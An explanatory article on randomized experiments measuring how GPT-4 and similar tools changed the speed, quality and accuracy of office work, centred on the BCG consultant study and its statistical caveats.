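# How much GPT-4 sped up and improved knowledge work and Python tasks, and who gained

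## What GPT-4 was and how its effect on work is measured

GPT-4 was a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on March 14, 2023. Users typed a question or instruction in plain words, and the model produced an answer, an essay, a plan or working computer code. Within months, researchers began running experiments in which some workers could use GPT-4, or a product built on it, and others could not. Those experiments are the best evidence on how much the model sped up office work and programming in 2023 and 2024, whether the work got better, and which workers gained.

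OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, GPT-4 solved 67.0% and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%. GPT-4 did much worse on hard problems from LeetCode, an interview-practice site for programmers, solving 3 of 45 compared with 31 of 41 easy ones. It also hallucinated, producing false statements as fluently as true ones, and OpenAI urged great care wherever reliability mattered.

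Workers used GPT-4 mainly through the paid version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot; the free version ran on GPT-3.5. Companies could also connect their own software to the model, and Microsoft built it into its search engine and office programs. OpenAI released a cheaper version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023 and a successor, GPT-4o, in May 2024, so a 2024 experiment on "GPT-4" may have tested a rather different model from one run in spring 2023.

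OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4. It removed the model from ChatGPT on April 30, 2025, according to its forum notice *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*. Its list of retired models, *Deprecations*, set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the main versions still sold to developers. OpenAI now directs customers to its much stronger GPT-6 models. Outsiders can therefore no longer easily rerun the experiments on the original model, and the results are findings about 2023 and 2024.

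### Why researchers hand out the AI by lot

Exam scores measure how a model performs alone, not how it affects the work of a person using it. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the field, most research on AI and jobs estimates "exposure" by asking experts or a language model which tasks in an occupation AI could perform. These estimates are forecasts, not observations of people working with AI. Measuring AI's effect on work requires comparing people who have it with people who do not.

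Comparing people who get a new tool with people who don't can easily mislead, because the two groups often differ in other ways. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large software company, some of whom got an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15%, based on comparing each agent with their own earlier record and allowing for the time of year and growing experience. Simply comparing the two groups would have put the gain at nearly 50%, since agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. But the agents who got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 an hour before it arrived.

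A randomized experiment avoids this problem by assigning people by chance to work with the AI tool (the AI group) or without it (the control group). With enough people, the two groups will be similar on average in skill, motivation, typing speed and even traits nobody measured. If their results then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the AI.

In the weeks just before GPT-4's release, Noy and Zhang ran an experiment with 453 college-educated professionals recruited online, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. It was published as *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2023). Each person did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone did the first task without being offered AI, which gave a baseline measure of their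 skill. Before the second, the AI group registered for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the control group registered for an unrelated text editor so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded every text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. The AI group took 40% less time, and its quality scores were 18% higher.

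In Noy and Zhang's experiment, only 80% of the AI group chose to use ChatGPT, while roughly 10 to 20% of the control group used it on their own initiative. The experiment therefore measured the effect of being offered ChatGPT, which Noy and Zhang treat as a lower bound on the effect of using it. In addition, 11% of the AI group and 6% of the control group dropped out before the end. If the extra dropouts were people who struggled with ChatGPT, the results would overstate its benefit. The result held up when Noy and Zhang checked for this using the baseline task and calculated how far uneven dropout could have moved it.

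### Time, tasks finished and quality

Experiments on GPT-4 at work mostly report three outcomes: how long a task takes, what share of a set of tasks people finish, and the quality or correctness of their work. The first two often measure the same gain. Suppose a memo takes 30 minutes without AI and 20 minutes with it. In a one-hour session, someone in the control group finishes two memos and someone in the AI group finishes three. AI has cut the time per memo by a third and raised output by half, but both figures reflect the same ten minutes saved on each memo, so adding them counts the gain twice.

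If the time per task falls by a share *s*, the number of tasks a person can finish in a fixed period rises by a share of 1/(1 − *s*) − 1. A 40% cut in time is therefore a 67% rise in output per hour. The rise in output is always the larger percentage, so the same result sounds more impressive when reported that way.

The two numbers sometimes measure different things. At the software company, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the time per customer chat fell by 8.5%. That alone would allow about 9% more chats an hour, but the number rose by roughly 15%. Agents could handle several chats at once, and the economists interpreted the difference as a sign that the assistant helped them do so. A fixed-length session can also hide part of a gain, because quick workers may finish a short list of tasks early, and their count of finished tasks then stops rising.

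Researchers measure quality separately from speed, since anyone can work faster by working carelessly. Where a task has a right answer, they count correct answers. Elsewhere they rely on quality scores, and graders disagree a good deal. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the marks that two graders gave the same text had a correlation of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement, so it mattered that three graders read each text. The writing tasks in that experiment called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose, and hardly ever for precise facts, which favors a model that sometimes invents facts.

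### Percentages, standard deviations and confidence intervals

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the Python problems and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%, so GPT-4's score was 18.9 percentage points higher. In relative terms it was 39% higher, since 18.9 is 39% of 48.1. A summary that mentions "a 39% improvement" without the two scores can easily lead readers to think the gap was 39 points.

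Relative differences are especially hard to interpret for quality scores because they depend on where the scale starts. On the second writing task, the average grade was 3.80 in the control group and 4.53 in the AI group, a difference of about 19% on a scale from 1 to 7. If the graders had scored the same texts from 0 to 6, giving each one point less, the difference would have been 26%.

For this reason researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread around their average. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations means that the AI moved the average by four tenths of that spread, whatever scale the graders used. Noy and Zhang put the gain in grades at 0.41 standard deviations in the comparison they plot. If grades followed a bell curve, that would lift a worker from the middle of the field to ahead of about 66 people in 100. The time savings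 were larger, at 0.75 standard deviations.

Any such figure comes from a limited number of people and would have differed somewhat with others. A confidence interval, usually set at 95%, gives the range of effect sizes that fits the data. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. For the gain in grades, the interval ran from 0.23 to 0.59, so the effect could be modest or quite big. Because the interval excludes zero, the result is "statistically significant", which means only that chance alone would seldom produce a gap so large.

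To separate quality from speed, Noy and Zhang required a fifth of their participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. In that group, grades were 0.33 standard deviations higher with ChatGPT, close to the main estimate, but the confidence interval included zero. This doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect, because the group was too small to tell a real gain from chance. The same caution applies to any trial that reports "no significant effect".

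### From the laboratory to the working day

Experiments also differ in how closely they resemble a normal job. In laboratory experiments, now usually run online, participants do short tasks written by the researchers. Noy and Zhang's experiment was of this kind, as was a 2022 experiment in which programmers built a small web server with or without GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. This setting gives clean measurements at low cost, but it favours AI because everything the model needs fits into a short prompt and workers have a direct reason to finish quickly. Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in the real economy. Two weeks later, participants who used ChatGPT in their actual jobs rated its usefulness there at 3.66 out of 5, against 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of those who did not use it at work said it was not helpful there, mostly because it lacked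 information about their customers and products.

Other researchers test a firm's own staff on realistic tasks, as in the 2023 experiment that gave management consultants GPT-4. The participants have the right training, and their employer has a stake in the result. But the tasks are only samples of the job, and participants don't face the later consequences of a bad answer.

In the third setting, a company introduces the tool into daily work and researchers study the company's records. This comes closest to what an employer wants to know, but the tool's effect is hardest to isolate. At the software company, managers decided who got the assistant and when. Access was randomized only in a pilot with about 50 workers, and the main results come from comparing agents who got access at different times. The outcome data are also less detailed, since a firm records what it needs for its own purposes.

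The choice of method probably affects the measured gain. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) pooled the early studies and found an average gain of 17%, with large differences between studies. It also found some evidence that experiments show larger gains than studies without random assignment. This may be because experimenters pick tasks that suit the tool, or because workers in a real rollout often ignore its suggestions. The support agents followed only 38% of them on average.

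### The first results: weaker workers gained most

Both studies that preceded the GPT-4 experiments found larger gains for workers who started with lower skill. In the writing experiment, people with low grades on the baseline task improved by one to two points on the seven-point scale and saved about ten minutes. People with high grades saved about as much time, and their grades did not change.

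Findings of this kind need to account for regression to the mean. Some people who score badly on a first task were unlucky and will do better on the second without help, while some top scorers will do worse. The control group shows how much of this catching-up happens without ChatGPT. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the AI group, so ChatGPT removed much of the original ranking. Differences in skill showed less because most of the AI group handed in text written largely by ChatGPT. A third reported submitting its first answer unedited, most of the others changed little, and their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT text.

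In customer support the mechanism seems to have been different. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an older model, and its makers had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour with it, while the most skilled fifth saw no significant change. Agents with two months on the job who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed the habits of good agents on to the rest, and they found no strong sign of regression to the mean. Their 2023 draft gave gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices, and the published version gives 15% on average and 30% for less skilled workers.

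AI may even have made the best agents slightly worse. Their share of resolved problems and their customers' satisfaction fell by small but measurable amounts, possibly because taking a ready-made suggestion was easier than thinking of a better reply. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top agents work.

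## Consultants developing a new product: more tasks, done faster and rated higher

The early studies tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on fairly routine work such as press releases and customer chats. In May and June 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm that hires about 1% of applicants, gave GPT-4 to some of its consultants. Researchers from Harvard, Wharton, Warwick and MIT advised on the design and analyzed the data. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reported that the consultants with GPT-4 finished more product-development tasks, and did them faster and better. A revised version, published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, describes the same experiment, but some of the best-known numbers changed.

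The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary of what GPT-4 could do. It handled some tasks easily and failed at others that looked just as hard to a person. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call a task "inside the frontier" if GPT-4 could do it well from a simple prompt, and "outside the frontier" if GPT-4 got it wrong without human correction. Of the 758 consultants, 385 developed a new product, which was inside the frontier. The other 373 worked on a business case outside it, where those with GPT-4 gave more wrong answers than those without.

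### Who took part and what each group received

BCG's global chief executive emailed the firm's consultants below management rank to ask for volunteers. Of the 852 who signed up, 758 took part, about 7% of the consultants at that level. Most were early in their careers, with up to four years of work experience on average, and many had degrees from universities such as Harvard, Yale and Oxford. Each set aside five consecutive hours.

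The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, balanced on gender, office location, time at BCG, native language and openness to new technology. Everyone first did a baseline task without AI. The control group then continued without AI, while a second group used GPT-4 through a chat platform that worked like ChatGPT and recorded every prompt and reply. A third group used the same platform after an overview of how to phrase requests so that the model gives useful answers. In the product-development arm, 130 people worked without AI, 129 had GPT-4 alone and 126 had GPT-4 with the overview.

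According to BCG, the overview took about 30 minutes. Participants heard advice on using GPT-4, saw an example, and then practiced on the baseline task they had just finished by hand. Of those with access to GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once, so the effect of being offered the tool was almost the same as the effect of using it, unlike in Noy and Zhang's experiment.

Consultants who took part in good faith earned a credit toward their annual bonus. The bottom 5% of performers lost the credit, and BCG told the supervisors of the top 20% how well they had done. The scheme did not reward speed. A senior BCG office head confirmed that the firm's normal evaluations don't count hours or days spent either, as long as the work arrives on time.

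### From a new drink to a new shoe

For the baseline task, participants imagined working for a beverage company. They had 30 minutes to suggest at least ten drinks for underserved markets, pick the best one, describe a prototype, list the steps to launch it and invent a name.

The main task was set at a footwear company and had 18 questions to answer in 90 minutes. The first five were the same as before, but about a shoe. Then participants divided the shoe market into groups of customers, wrote a slogan for each group and proposed ways to test the slogans. They wrote a 500-word memo to their boss, planned a focus group, listed competitors, drafted an inspiring memo to employees and wrote copy for a press release. The last question asked for the outline of a magazine article of about 2,500 words on the whole process. The researchers made it long so that nobody would run out of work before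 the session ended.

An executive at a large footwear company said the questions matched that company's own process almost exactly. The only missing step was checking how the new shoe would fit with existing products, which made no sense for a fictional firm. Leaving it out probably helped GPT-4 somewhat, because that step requires inside company knowledge, which Noy and Zhang's participants found ChatGPT lacked when they used it at work.

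The choice of task matters even more for interpreting the results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the questions beforehand and kept them because GPT-4 answered them well with simple prompts, so a gain was likely from the start. The experiment measures how large that gain was on suitable work, but not what share of a consultant's week such work takes up.

Students from a leading MBA program graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. Each question tested creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness, and the graders had a short description of what each score meant. For creativity, 3 to 4 meant that the ideas mostly built on existing ones, 5 to 6 that some were novel, and 7 to 8 that they were highly original. A consultant's quality score is their average grade across the questions they answered.

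### More tasks in less time

| | Control group | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 18 questions finished | 82.4% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.9 |
| Quality score (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

Consultants with GPT-4 alone finished 9.0 percentage points more of the questions than the control group, and those who also had the overview finished 11.1 points more. The average gain of about 10 points is 12.2% of the control group's 82.4% completion rate, which is the figure in the paper's summary. Consultants without AI finished about 15 of the 18 questions, and those with AI finished between 16 and 17.

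The researchers measured speed by how many seconds each person took to reach the final question. The control group took 5,023 seconds. The group with GPT-4 alone took 1,388 fewer seconds (27.6%), and the group with GPT-4 and the overview took 1,129 fewer (22.5%). The two reductions average 25.1%, which by the conversion given earlier would let someone do about 33% more work per hour.

The gains in speed and in tasks completed overlap, because people who work faster also leave fewer questions blank. The average consultant without AI reached the last question with about six minutes left, while the average consultant with AI had at least 25.

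The 90-minute limit probably makes the time saving look smaller than it was. A consultant who needed two hours for the first 17 questions couldn't record a time above 90 minutes, and the control group's average was already close to that limit. But participants couldn't leave early, so they had little reason to hurry. Both groups might have worked differently with bonuses for speed.

### Why the 40% quality gain became 32%

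On the published grades, GPT-4 alone raised the quality score by 1.307 points over the control group's 4.375, a gain of 29.9%. GPT-4 with the overview raised it by 1.482 points, or 33.9%, making the average gain about 32%. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 1.2 to 1.4 points and from 1.4 to 1.6, so the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. They held in all four categories of question and after accounting for spelling and grammar. A spelling and grammar checker found nothing to flag in about 73% of AI users' answers and 50% of the control group's.

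Based on the rank statistics in the published paper, a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 alone would outscore a randomly chosen consultant without AI about 93 times in 100. A consultant with GPT-4 and the overview would do so about 98 times in 100.

The gain is around three standard deviations, but this is hardly comparable with the 0.41 in Noy and Zhang's experiment, because each BCG score averages up to 18 answers, with three graders for each. That much averaging removes most of the chance variation in people's scores, so the same gain in points equals many more standard deviations. On the grading guide, AI moved the average consultant from just above the 3-to-4 band to the upper end of the 5-to-6 band, a solid improvement but still short of "highly original".

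The 2023 working paper reported a gain of "more than 40%", which many people still quote. It used the same calculation as the published version, but each answer had two graders instead of three. In the working paper, the control group's average grade was 4.099, and the gains were 1.556 and 1.746 points, or 38.0% and 42.5%.

The change in graders hardly affected the AI users' scores, which averaged 5.66 and 5.85 in the working paper and 5.68 and 5.86 in print. But the control group's average rose from 4.10 to 4.38, which cut the headline improvement by eight percentage points. If the team simply added a third grade to the first two, the new graders must have given the control group about 4.9 and the AI users about 5.8. That is a gap of roughly 0.9 points, compared with 1.65 from the first two graders. The grading may have changed in other ways too, because the working paper also mentions graders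 from BCG, while the published paper mentions only MBA students.

GPT-4 also graded the answers, and it scored the control group higher than the human graders did, at 7.10. The gains it measured, 1.22 and 1.35 points, were close to the human graders' figures. Because the control group's score was higher, those gains work out to smaller percentages, 17.1% and 19.0%.

### Shoe designers grade the answers again

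MBA students know more about business plans than about footwear, and fluent writing might have impressed them more than it should have. So the researchers hired product and industrial design students who had experience with footwear. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* calls these students experts.

These graders began with the first question, which asked for at least ten shoe ideas. The researchers split the lists into single ideas, shuffled them and asked the graders to score each one for creativity, ignoring grammar and spelling. Each idea received four scores. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 alone scored 11.7% higher than the control group's, and those from consultants who also had the overview scored 14.0% higher. Both gains are less than half the size of the main result.

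Three of the designers then graded the answers to all 18 questions, with two of them reading each answer. Their grades showed gains of 35.9% and 38.9%, larger than those from the MBA students' grades.

| Who graded what | Control group's average | Gain with GPT-4 alone | Gain with GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graders per answer, all questions (2023) | 4.10 | 38.0% | 42.5% |
| Three graders per answer, all questions (2026) | 4.38 | 29.9% | 33.9% |
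| Design students, all questions | 4.50 | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| Design students, single shoe ideas | 4.04 | 11.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4, all questions | 7.10 | 17.1% | 19.0% |

The designers' grades for all 18 questions make it unlikely that the MBA students were just naive about shoes. The smaller gain on single ideas suggests that much of GPT-4's benefit came from developing an idea in full, with an argument and polished text, and less from having a cleverer idea. The gain could also have been smaller because of the stricter instructions, under which only creativity counted.

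Grading ideas one at a time also doesn't show how much they repeat each other. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a Google language tool to convert each idea into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar each consultant's ideas were to those of others in the same group. The ideas of consultants with GPT-4 resembled each other more than the control group's did, and BCG put the loss of diversity at 41%. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the question themselves in 100 separate sessions, the ideas were the most alike of all. This hardly matters to a consultant who needs one good proposal, but a company that collects ideas from a few hundred people in the hope of finding an unusual one may well lose out.

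### What the prompting overview added

Half an hour of instruction raised the quality score by 0.175 points, or about four percentage points, beyond the gain from GPT-4 alone. The difference was statistically significant with the MBA students' grades, borderline with the designers' grades for all 18 questions, and not significant with the designers' grades for single ideas. The instruction did not clearly affect how many questions people finished. Those who had it took about four minutes longer to reach the last question than those with GPT-4 alone, though this could be chance.

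Copying from GPT-4 may help explain the better grades. The researchers used the records of every chat to compare each submitted answer with the closest reply that GPT-4 had given the same person, and counted how many characters would have to change to make the two match. A score of 1 meant an exact copy, and 0 meant that every character differed. Participants' average scores were most often about 0.87, so a typical participant pasted in GPT-4's text and changed a few words. Consultants who had received the overview copied more than the others.

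Consultants who copied more of GPT-4's text also tended to get higher grades. BCG calculated that for every 10% that an answer differed from GPT-4's draft, the consultant ranked about 17 places lower out of 100 for quality. Similarly, Noy and Zhang had found that participants' edits to ChatGPT's text did not improve their grades.

Copying was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the better grades. Someone who got an excellent answer from GPT-4 after several rounds of prompting would have little left to edit, and would look like a copier. Dell'Acqua and colleagues raised this possibility but couldn't separate the two explanations. The overview may have taught people to prompt better, or it may have made them trust the model more. Both would help on the shoe task. In the business case, where GPT-4's answer was wrong, more trust could hurt, and consultants with the overview did worse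 than those without it.

### Did weaker consultants gain the most?

The best-known claim from this arm is that lower-scoring consultants gained more from AI. In the working paper, AI users who scored in the lower half on the drink task improved by 43% from that task to the shoe task, while those in the upper half improved by 17%. Co-author Ethan Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, presented this as evidence that AI levels out differences in skill. Using the new grades, Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives smaller gains of 31% and 11%.

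The 43% and 17% gains compare AI users with their own earlier scores on a different task, with no control group. They therefore don't isolate the effect of AI as the 32% above does by comparing people with and without GPT-4 on the same task. Some of the lower half's gain could be regression to the mean, because that half includes both weak consultants and decent ones who happened to score badly on the earlier task.

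Suppose that, of 60 consultants, 30 deserve a 4 and 30 deserve a 5. On the baseline task, luck lowers the scores of a third of each group by one point, raises another third by one point, and leaves the rest unchanged. The baseline scores are ten 3s, twenty 4s, twenty 5s and ten 6s. The lower-scoring half averages 3.67 but deserves an average of 4.33, because a third of its members deserve a 5. The upper half averages 5.33 but deserves 4.67. On a second task, good and bad luck balance out within each half, so without GPT-4 each half would average what it deserves. Now suppose that GPT-4 adds exactly 1.5 points to everyone's score.

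| | Baseline score | Second score without AI | Second score with AI | Apparent gain for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 3.67 | 4.33 | 5.83 | 59% |
| Upper half | 5.33 | 4.67 | 6.17 | 16% |

GPT-4 helped everyone in this example equally, yet the lower half appears to have gained almost four times as much in percentage terms. Part of that difference comes from dividing by a lower starting score, and the rest from luck evening out. The remedy is to split the control group in the same way and subtract the change in each half. In the example, the control group's lower half would rise by 0.67 points and its upper half would fall by 0.67, so subtracting would give the correct gain of 1.5 points for both halves.

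*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends the same check, describing control-group data as one of the best ways to reveal regression to the mean. Readers of One Useful Thing proposed it for the BCG experiment, but neither the working paper nor the published version and its appendices include it. The charts that compare the two halves cover only people who had GPT-4.

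UX Tigers, a website on user experience, reads the working paper's chart as showing shoe-task scores of 5.79 for the lower half and 6.09 for the upper half. The 43% and 17% gains imply baseline scores of about 4.05 and 5.2, so the gap between the halves shrank from about 1.15 points to 0.30. In the paper's regression over all three groups, including the control group, a consultant who scored one point higher on the drink task scored only 0.16 points higher on the shoe task. At that rate, a baseline gap of 1.15 would predict a later gap of about 0.19. The AI users' gap of 0.30 is no smaller than that, so on this rough comparison the narrowing seems to have happened across the whole sample.

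This evidence is only suggestive, because the regression assumes that performance on the two tasks was linked equally strongly in every group, and two thirds of the people in it had AI. If the link was much stronger among the consultants without GPT-4, AI did narrow the gap between better and worse performers. Separate results for the better and worse performers in the control group would settle the question.

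The spread of final scores, which can be compared directly with the control group, doesn't support leveling either. In the published tables, quality scores on the shoe task varied more among AI users than among people working without AI, with a standard deviation of 0.61 with GPT-4 alone and 0.52 with the overview, compared with 0.45 in the control group. BCG wrote that GPT-4 dramatically reduced the variation in performance, but it relied on GPT-4's own grades when it compared baseline scores with later ones. An average over 18 answers also naturally varies less than an average over five, which alone would make scores look more even on the shoe task, with or without AI.

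The 43% and 17% gains average 30%, well below the 40% gain over the control group in the same paper. The newer figures, 31% and 11%, average 21%, compared with a 32% gain over the control group. This is probably because consultants without AI scored lower on the shoe task than on the drink task, perhaps because the shoe task was longer or because different people graded it, which BCG noted may have happened. Comparing people with their own earlier scores therefore understated the average benefit of GPT-4 and exaggerated the difference between the two halves.

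The equalizing effect may still be real. Noy and Zhang found a much weaker link between first and second grades with ChatGPT than without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026), a later randomized experiment, compared people with more and less education. Years of schooling don't depend on luck during a baseline task, so the problem is much smaller there. AI improved both groups' performance and helped the less educated more. But participants did better on follow-up work only if they had used AI heavily and engaged with the task. That fits a suspicion in *AI and jobs* that much of the leveling on simple writing tasks comes from people submitting AI text unchanged.

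At BCG, the upper half of the AI users also improved, and the experiment gives clear evidence that GPT-4 helped strong consultants on this task. The evidence that it helped weaker consultants more is much less convincing.

### Limits of the product-development result

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* names subjective grading as a key limitation. A marketing slogan has no correct answer, and graders can share a bias toward the kind of prose GPT-4 writes. Agreement between graders on single answers averaged 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.14 to 0.59 depending on the question. Much of the disagreement came from some graders being harsher than others, with average marks from 4.0 to 7.1. A measure that allows for such differences gave 0.81, a high level of agreement. Harshness doesn't favor either side in a blind comparison, but a shared taste for fluent text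 would favor GPT-4. The designers' second round of grading only partly addresses this, because they read the same fluent text.

The participants were volunteers early in their consulting careers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that more experienced managers might get different results, and that "lower skill" at BCG still means very skilled by ordinary standards. They argue that other graduate jobs involve a similar mix of activities, which makes the result somewhat more general, but they tested only one firm. BCG also had an interest in the outcome. It collected the data, three of the paper's nine authors worked there in 2023, and another advised it on AI strategy.

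Incentives also limit how far the result applies. BCG rewards good work delivered within a set time, as did the experiment's bonus scheme. In jobs that pay by the piece or track minutes per call, workers might use GPT-4 to finish sooner and let quality slip. The experiment openly encouraged people to use GPT-4, and nearly everyone with access did. Where using AI is optional, early users tend to be men and people who are confident with technology, so the gains in an ordinary office could go to a rather different group.

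## Consultants solving a business case: faster but more often wrong

The other 373 BCG consultants worked on a case with a right answer. They advised the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children, on which brand to invest in to raise revenue. Each consultant had a spreadsheet of the three brands' finances and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words that named one brand, justified the choice and suggested ways to improve it. Consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner and wrote more persuasive memos than the control group, but they chose the wrong brand more than twice as often.

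### A case built so that GPT-4 would fail

BCG and the researchers started from the kind of case the firm uses in its job interviews. They wanted a problem that consultants would solve but GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions, figures and interviews. The spreadsheet alone seemed to answer the question, but details in the interview notes changed what the figures meant, and a consultant who read both carefully would choose a different brand. As an invented example, a table might show one brand growing fastest while a store manager mentions in passing that the growth came from a single clearance sale. The team tested the case beforehand and revised it several times to make sure GPT-4 could not solve it without human guidance.

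All the consultants first did a similar case without AI, about whether Kleding should focus on its own stores, franchise stores or online sales. For the main task, they worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after the prompting overview, as in the product-development arm. This time they could hand in their work as soon as they were done, so the recorded times are how long they chose to spend. BCG consultants marked each recommendation as right or wrong. GPT-4 also marked them, and its marks matched the human ones in more than 97% of cases.

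| | Control group | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average minutes spent | 37.7 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Persuasiveness and coherence (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

In the control group, 20 people chose the wrong brand, compared with 35 in the group with GPT-4 alone and 50 in the group that also had the overview. GPT-4 alone lowered the share of right answers by 13.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 points. GPT-4 with the overview lowered it by 24.5 points, with an interval of roughly 14 to 35. Neither drop is likely to be due to chance, though the true size of each could be quite different from the estimate.

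### Why "19% less likely" means 19 percentage points

Across the two AI groups, 159 of 244 consultants (65.2%) chose the right brand, compared with 84.5% of the control group, a difference of 19.3 percentage points. In the abstract of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that consultants using AI were "19% less likely" to produce correct solutions, but later in the article they correctly give the difference as 19 percentage points.

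The share of correct answers fell from 84.5% without AI to 65.2% with it, a drop of 19.3 percentage points, or about 23% in relative terms. The phrase "19% less likely", read literally, would put AI users at about 68% correct. The relative drop was 16% with GPT-4 alone and 29% with the overview. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to 34.8%.

### Half an hour left on the clock

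Consultants with GPT-4 alone spent 18% less time on the case than the control group, and those who also had the overview spent 30% less. The group with GPT-4 alone had apparently already been somewhat quicker on the baseline task. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences between people, the time saved with GPT-4 alone fell to about 12%, while the time saved with the overview hardly changed.

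Everyone had an hour, and the average consultant with GPT-4 handed in the memo with about half an hour left. Time pressure can't explain the extra mistakes, because most of them could have reread the interviews and still submitted early.

The time saved and the accuracy lost almost exactly cancel out. If each group had kept working on similar cases at the same speed and accuracy, the control group would have produced 1.35 right answers an hour and each AI group 1.37. This comparison still favors the AI groups, because it counts only the time lost on a wrong answer, and a company that invests in the wrong brand loses far more than that.

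### Better memos for the wrong brand

A second set of marks, from 1 to 10, measured how clear, coherent and persuasive each memo was. Business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part gave these marks without being told which brand was right. GPT-4 alone raised the average by 1.05 points, or 17.9%, and GPT-4 with the overview raised it by 1.47 points, or 25.1%.

The gain also appeared in memos that recommended the wrong brand. Without AI, these memos averaged 5.33. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the consultants, they scored about 1.8 points higher with GPT-4 alone and about 1.4 points higher with GPT-4 plus the overview. That puts them around 7, above the 5.95 average for memos written without AI that recommended the right brand. A manager who took good writing as a sign of good analysis would have trusted the wrong memos written with AI more than the right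 ones written without it.

These figures are rough because only 20 people in the control group got the case wrong, and each confidence interval runs from near zero to about three points. The comparison is also no longer fully randomized. Some of the people who got the case wrong with GPT-4 would have solved it without GPT-4, and they may have been better writers than the 20 who failed on their own.

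### Why skilled consultants accepted a wrong answer

The consultants with GPT-4 didn't have to use its answer, and they had the same files as the control group, most of whom solved the case. At least 23% of the consultants who would have solved it without AI must have got it wrong with GPT-4. The share was higher if GPT-4 also helped some consultants solve the case who would otherwise have failed.

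The researchers' main explanation is overreliance, meaning that people check a tool's output less carefully than the task requires. Psychologists studied this idea in the 1990s as "automation bias" and found that people working with imperfect automated aids could do worse than people without them. Before this study, Dell'Acqua had described the same problem among recruiters using AI as "falling asleep at the wheel."

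The results for the prompting overview fit this explanation. Consultants who had it spent nearly five minutes less on the case than those with GPT-4 alone, and 10.6 percentage points fewer of them got it right. The researchers assigned the overview at random, so this comparison is the experiment's best evidence on what lowered accuracy. The difference in time was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was borderline, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the overview had no effect. On the shoe task, people with the overview also copied more of GPT-4's text. The half hour of instruction seems to have led people to hand more of the work to GPT-4 without checking it more closely.

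### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

Steven Randazzo of Warwick Business School and several authors of the original study then examined how the 244 consultants with GPT-4 had used it on this case. The platform had recorded their chats, and some of the findings come from follow-up interviews. The team sorted people by whether they or GPT-4 decided what needed doing, and whether they or GPT-4 decided how to do it. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, summarizes the three groups that came out:

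- "Cyborgs", 60% of the consultants, chose what to work on but talked each step through with GPT-4, accepting some suggestions and arguing with others.
- "Centaurs", 14%, kept control of both decisions and used GPT-4 for specific jobs, such as looking up a formula or polishing their own text.
- "Self-automators", 27%, gave GPT-4 nearly the whole task.

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. A typical self-automator pasted all the material into one prompt. Among self-automators, 44% submitted the reply unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

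Centaurs, who did the analysis themselves, chose the right brand most often. This gives general support to the idea that overreliance on GPT-4 led to mistakes. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote the least persuasive ones.

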